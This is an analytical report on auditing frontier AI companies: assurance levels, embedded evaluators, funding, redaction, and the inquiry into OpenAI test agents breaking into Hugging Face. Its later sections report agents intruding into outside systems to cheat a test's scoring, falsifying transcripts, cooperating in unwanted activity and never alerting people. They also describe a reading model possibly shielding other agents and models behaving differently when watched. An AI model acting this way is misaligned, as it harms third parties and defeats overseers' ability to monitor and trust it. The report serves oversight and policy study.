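Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a high grade doesn't show that an audit asked the right question, and that a badly designed audit with a good grade yields only "well-attested irrelevance". In their own example, all four faults concern the buying company's money or its records, and none covers an honest supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejects. An audit could therefore score (3, 3, 3) without anyone asking whether small suppliers now wait longer to be paid.

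To find out, the auditor would need evidence from the suppliers, which the protocol doesn't grade properly. The grading rule gives 1 to a provider's log, 2 or 3 to sealed records, and 0 to everything else. Read literally, it gives a supplier's ordinary accounts 0, the same as the agent's description of itself, even though the buying company can't alter those accounts. The lowest-graded record sets the evidence grade for the whole audit, so using the accounts would reduce it to 0, while an auditor who ignored the suppliers could keep the 3.

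For this kind of evidence, independence should depend on whether anyone who benefits from the conclusion could have altered the record. That includes an outside supplier, which may exaggerate what it is owed in a dispute. But the buyer and the supplier have opposing interests, so when their accounts agree, the auditor has good reason to believe both. When they disagree, the bank's records might show which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the supplier's invoices come from an agent built on the same model as the buyer's, since both agents could make the same mistake.

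The auditor should also choose which suppliers to ask, using a list of everyone who sent the company an invoice, because the company might suggest its happiest suppliers and a request for complaints would attract the angriest. Small suppliers may need a promise of confidentiality before they criticise a large customer.

The clinic case is harder, because the patients who lose appointments have almost no records of their own. The clinic has the waiting times, but if it deployed the agent, it is also being audited. It could give a health regulator a sealed copy of its waiting times before the agent starts work, and update the copy every month.

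## Outside review of frontier AI companies

A regulator could keep a copy of the clinic's waiting times, but only the company that built the agent's model knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and which unreleased versions its staff use. The companies that build the most capable models are called frontier AI companies. In 2026 several outside organisations began to examine these companies from the inside, mostly on terms the companies could have refused.

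### Auditing the company as well as the model

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still misjudge the company's risks. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the best-known product, while staff use an internal version with wider permissions.
- The company adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the audit, so the results no longer apply.
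- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets tools and a long task.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server and run it without any safeguards.

The auditor would examine models and the software around them, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware records can reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews about governance can reveal that staff cut corners in ways policy documents would not show. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. That is much stricter than the first DSA audits, in which auditors often reached no conclusion on the most contested duties.

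Some of the paper's contributors stand to gain from more audits. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models, and of UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which work in testing and insurance. The paper, which has three METR employees among its authors, also counts a METR review of an Anthropic report among the first audits to reach its lowest level of assurance. These interests are a reason to be careful with its claims about how much auditing is needed, but they matter less for its account of how audits go wrong, which fits the cases in New York and Europe.

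### Four levels of assurance

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. Unlike Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades of independence, they also rise when the auditor has more time and access.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, and a few internal documents | Glaring faults | Any deliberate concealment |
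| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud and hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
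| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 look for mistakes and largely assume that the company is honest. From AAL-3 upwards, they also look for lies, and someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

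Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only AAL-1 was feasible when they wrote. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and others invested heavily. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

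### Which social harms count

Under the proposal, audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as fraud or a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or users' data
- "emergent social phenomena", meaning serious harms that arise when people interact with AI, without misuse or a malfunction.

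The last category covers much less of AI's effect on society than its name suggests. Its examples are addiction, emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm, which mainly affect the people using the AI. Brundage and colleagues leave out what they call structural risks, including economic transformation, the gradual loss of skills and society's greater vulnerability to power cuts. They concentrate on harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. Their framework isn't designed for auditing structural risks, though they don't oppose such audits.

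Unintended behaviour includes errors that harm third parties, so an audit would cover a booking agent that cancelled a stranger's appointment by mistake. It wouldn't clearly cover an agent that took the last appointment for its own user, since nobody misused the agent and it worked as intended. An audit also wouldn't cover the double-booking setting, because a deployer chose it and the proposal covers only developers, although Brundage and colleagues want separate assessments of deployed systems too.

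They checked their categories against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only entries that didn't fit involved systems that weren't frontier AI, such as Waymo's cars, or didn't involve very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the categories cover reported incidents. But the database, like other forms of incident reporting, would miss small harms to many people, such as longer waits at a clinic.

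Current rules cover even less. According to the paper, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but only partly covers emergent social phenomena. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't cover emergent social phenomena.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR is a non-profit organisation that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot worked like this:

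1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

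METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The pilot followed METR's (2025) November plan to assess each company as a whole and to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for new products. This approach suits companies whose staff may use a powerful model before any customer does. The public report also improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some reports for approval.

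METR acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses, including that any company could leave without the public knowing, at any time before it approved the release of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst private report had left, the public report would have covered the other four, and readers wouldn't have known about the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but New York's employers showed what can happen when companies can keep bad audits private. METR could close this gap by naming the participants at the start.

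Companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR promised to mention redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and says it noted all the important ones. Readers have to trust that judgement. METR acknowledges removing some interesting supporting details without saying so in the text.

The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Because METR needed to stay on good terms with them, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a business choosing an agent would want such comparisons.

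The pilot looks closest to AAL-1. It lasted a month and relied heavily on information from the companies, though it covered more of each company's activity than an AAL-1 audit of a single system would.

### How much access is enough?

Auditors and companies tend to negotiate over access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether data (the number of queries an auditor can send to the model) and computing power could make up for limited access.

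They simulated the auditor with a small neural network called a probe, which they trained on three tasks. For each task they varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large the probe was. A model processes information in a series of hidden layers, so they opened these to the probe one at a time, starting from the output.

| Question for the auditor | Models tested | What helped most |
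|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four large language models | The first hidden layer that became visible, with modest help from data and computing power |

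The fairness result makes sense because the gap between two groups is a difference between averages, which chance affects less as the number of queries grows, as with the selection rates in New York's hiring audits. If a model makes yes-or-no decisions and half of them are yes, an auditor can measure the gap to within about 20 percentage points with 50 queries per group, and to within about two points with 4,800. Examining the model's internals is a poor substitute for running those extra queries.

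Manipulation can be hard to notice because a substituted answer can look normal. If an auditor asks about one applicant and the bank shows the decision its software made about another, the auditor may need to see inside the model to discover the substitution.

The researchers then looked for combinations of resources that gave equally good results. If 400 queries without access to the internals worked as well as 100 with it, a company that wanted to protect its secrets could offer the auditor 300 more queries instead of access. This seems useful for settling some disputes, but not those in which the auditor suspects manipulation. Even for lie detection, more access didn't always help when the probes were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, whereas more computing power still did.

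Most of the models were tiny, and the largest probe had only 200,000 parameters, so the exact trade-offs between resources won't carry over to a frontier company. A better auditing method might also do more with the same resources. The experiments didn't test interviews with staff, or the documents and logs that Goyal and colleagues suggest adding. Since "data" here means queries to a model, a company could give an auditor plenty of all three resources without revealing anything about the people the model's users compete with.

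### Promises and duties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
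- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could probably keep its promise with a short review by a firm it chooses.

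Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. The criticism is right, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

The next table separates what companies have promised from what the law requires.

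| Arrangement | What it asks of companies | Promise or duty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Let an outsider assess safety controls | Promise |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outsiders work inside the company | Promise |
| EU code of practice | Manage listed risks from general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign, but a way to meet legal duties under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Report "critical safety incidents" | Duty |
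| Illinois law | Have an independent audit every year | Duty for large frontier developers from 2028 |

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of some of these companies' services and will soon cover ChatGPT, but it applies to large platforms and search engines, not to AI developers as such.

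A company can't withdraw from a legal duty after a bad result, but the duty doesn't guarantee a good audit. New York's hiring law also imposes a duty, and employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on who counts as independent and what the auditors have to examine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

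Six days later Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to get employee-like access and would publish its results. METR has since released an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

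OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines descriptions from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but many of the terms reported in its article come from the announcements.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
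|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months inside OpenAI, which can withhold some information and selects the staff to interview |
| METR | Whether models behave as intended, and how OpenAI monitors them | "Agreed" access, narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
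| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to embed them, but finds that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The restrictions on conversation seem the most serious problem. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule might well deter employees from raising embarrassing concerns. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

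OpenAI replies that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. These options make the arrangement workable, but OpenAI still controls much of the evidence.

Complete access could make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, but warned that those who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, expects "cultural capture". Rotating auditors would help, and so would the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues want before anyone moves between a company and its auditor.

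An evaluator with an employee's account may also see unusual behaviour from the model. Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI company. Although the average effect was small, embedded evaluators should also test the product from an ordinary customer's account.

### Who should pay?

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture. It asks frontier companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

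Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic argues that the work is urgent and that pooled or government money should fund it in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This arrangement is reasonable in that the company that creates a risk should pay to have it checked, and no public fund is ready to take over. But Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

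Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluation. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 400 times the lowest estimate for a single AAL-2 audit. Accenture will want a return on its share, and the other frontier companies are its most likely customers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will work with other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but a harsh report on one client could still deter the others.

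Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the models. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience with this work as an advantage, and it could be one when auditing agents. A consultant who has watched agents at work in a hospital may know more about what goes wrong there than a specialist who has only tested models.

METR accepts no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Other donations provide most of its funding, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. That seems a better basis for independence, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. More importantly, it depends on them for access,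 and the pilot showed that this dependence can soften a report even without payment.

### Who decides what the public can read?

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, since details of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals and training methods are valuable to competitors. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a code name (METR, 2026).

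Amodei wants Anthropic to keep the right to redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose of outside review. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Chiodo and Edwards are both close to businesses that sell advice or audits, but neither would obviously profit from a ban on redactions.

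A complete ban on redactions would probably leave evaluators without access to the most important evidence. It is safer to let someone other than the company see what was removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Evaluators can also publish successive versions of their work. When METR (2026) revised its review of an Anthropic risk report in May, it released both the original and the update, with an appendix on the differences.

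Allowing a company to remove proprietary information from an evaluator's report could hide how its agents affect people other than their users. For example, an evaluator with an employee's access could find out how many clinic appointments a company's agents book in each city, which the clinics can't tell. Publishing that total wouldn't help criminals or identify patients, but it would show competitors how much business the company has. Under Amodei's terms, Anthropic could therefore ask the evaluator to remove it.

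## The inquiry into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Evaluators inside frontier AI companies mostly look for harm that might happen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and the customers whose data it stored were outsiders to the test. OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done.

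### Three people, six days and seven questions

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw came from the last week of that period. The misbehaviour lasted more than two months. OpenAI dates the first related activity to early May, and its agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

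OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions:

- Which models were involved?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were good enough.

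Those exclusions matter because OpenAI's own report discloses that one of its teams had noticed agents misbehaving in late May, and that staff who investigated related activity on 27 June advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An auditor would want to know who had seen those signals and why the testing continued, but the public has only OpenAI's answers. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found a number of new weaknesses. Their work helps in assessing the safeguards, but it doesn't explain the decisions made in May and June.

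OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the terms of the work. The company limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had over 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

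The investigators' 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page report both appeared on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report covers the whole sequence of events but omits the exact instructions it gave the agents. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, so their report is not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

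### Checking for missing records

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators couldn't tell what the selection left out.

OpenAI had also given the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. On their second visit, the investigators used these to check how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

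For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. METR concludes that the agents in its final set of 1,300 transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. One miss in 100 is also consistent with a true figure of about 95%, so "well over" may be a slight overstatement. If the inquiry had ended after two days, it would have relied on less than a third of the activity.

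Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the check couldn't reveal anything missing from both. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the improvement. METR confirms that the company invited the investigators back twice, let them question nine researchers in some depth and raised their data-processing limit tenfold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and the investigation independent, and says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's own findings. "Independent" fairly describes the people who reached the conclusions, but it fits the evidence less well because OpenAI supplied all of it.

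### Using a model involved in the incident to read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading all 1,300 transcripts at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours. That is more than ten years of full-time work for three people.

The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, for most of the reading. It searched the transcripts for certain behaviours, picked out examples and wrote summaries. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, which the investigators couldn't check thoroughly either.

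They had three doubts about the model's work. The first was that it made mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model was also too trusting. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it replied that the first copy may have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the action.

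The last doubt was whether GPT-5.6 Sol was being honest. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to protect them. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

These doubts affect some findings more than others. A person can read a quotation in its original context and confirm that an agent wrote it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it depends on whether the model detected and reported the exceptions. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, which a later search found.

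Hugging Face used a different model for its own investigation. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it analysed more than 17,000 logged events with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched models for this reason rather than for independence.

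METR's team could have used such a model to review the transcripts a second time, running it on OpenAI's computers to keep the transcripts inside the company. Models from different developers can miss the same things, but a second review by a model with no part in the incident would have removed one reason for doubt. The investigators could also have planted invented acts of deception in the transcripts and counted how many each model found.

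### METR's plan for finding causes

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal for inquiries of this kind, which METR published on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Companies would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users, and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead each investigation or at least review it thoroughly. METR's four-company pilot had already documented 44 incidents.

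An inquiry would first establish what the agents did and under what conditions, and whether they might have done something worse. It would then look for the causes of their behavior in the models' training and assess whether the company's planned remedies would address those causes. The table compares the proposal with the work at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but the main model was not |
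| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering just over 90% of the agents' message activity |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Ask whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Judge the company's remedies | Out of scope |

Researchers could investigate even more deeply by retraining a model without certain data and seeing whether its behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

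The most important missing item is probably the first. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the main model and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing what the model would do in a slightly different situation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes a case where investigators could run such a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted to attack a real software project during an evaluation by UK AISI. When Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the transcript, it began the attack again in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the cause lay partly in the model and not only in the situation.

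Even without such tests, the OpenAI inquiry improved the explanation of the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents broke in to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, so hiding the answers better would have done little good. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone. An easy way to report an impossible task might have helped.

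Facts of this kind are also useful outside the company. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that it is critical for policymakers to know what people have observed AI systems do.

### Broader terms at Anthropic

METR has since obtained broader access at Anthropic, where Claude models had entered other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the initial agreement lasts eight weeks and that both sides can agree to extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. These terms should let METR investigate whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, which it couldn't do at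 OpenAI. On 23 November, more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR had not yet listed any results.

The inquiry was useful before it began. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts for its own review, and had scanned about 141,000, but the search missed a set containing the fourth incident. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second search of 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as serious. This is reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to detect misbehaviour by Claude models.

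### What Hugging Face and its users lost

The OpenAI inquiry established almost nothing about losses, because the extent of the break-in was outside its scope. The available information comes from the two companies. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It was still checking whether the incident had affected customers' data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises a later account in which the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and a database. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets.

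A full account would also include the time people spent dealing with the incident. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If 60,000 users each spent ten minutes replacing tokens, for example, they would have lost 10,000 hours in total.

METR does not mention any role for Hugging Face or its users in its account of how the questions were set. Hugging Face had its own logs and could at least investigate for itself. It brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. According to Fortune (2026), it also published a 23-page technical report, to which OpenAI contributed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He also called for "radical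 transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Hugging Face's customers were in a weaker position. The owner of a copied dataset would want to know who had seen it, whether every copy had been deleted and who would pay for any damage, but none of the seven questions covers this. Since OpenAI could add a question of its own, Hugging Face and its customers could reasonably have been allowed to add one too.

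Other victims may be harder to reach. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in one of the Anthropic incidents, the model viewed personal information about someone connected with the organisation it attacked. Anthropic notified the organisation, but that person may have to rely on the organisation to tell them. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in the article, argues that prosecutors must investigate when a victim of such an attack files a criminal complaint. The rules differ between countries, but a legal case could give victims some control over which questions are asked.

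### Harm without an incident

An inquiry like this can begin only after someone notices an incident. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it before anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later, partly by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face's records. A smaller company with weaker security might never have noticed the break-in. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and went undetected until August.

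Someone also has to disclose the incident. Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI didn't disclose this until Reuters reported it.

The clinic agent would probably never cause an incident in METR's sense, because it is working as intended when it takes the last appointment. Investigators could search 481 million of its transcripts for unauthorised access and find only successful bookings.

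A change in outcomes could start an inquiry without a break-in or a complaint. If patients without agents began to wait 20% longer at clinics where agents are common than at similar clinics where they are rare, a health regulator could investigate and require the AI companies to supply their booking records. Some of these investigations would find a cause other than agents, such as a doctor on sick leave.
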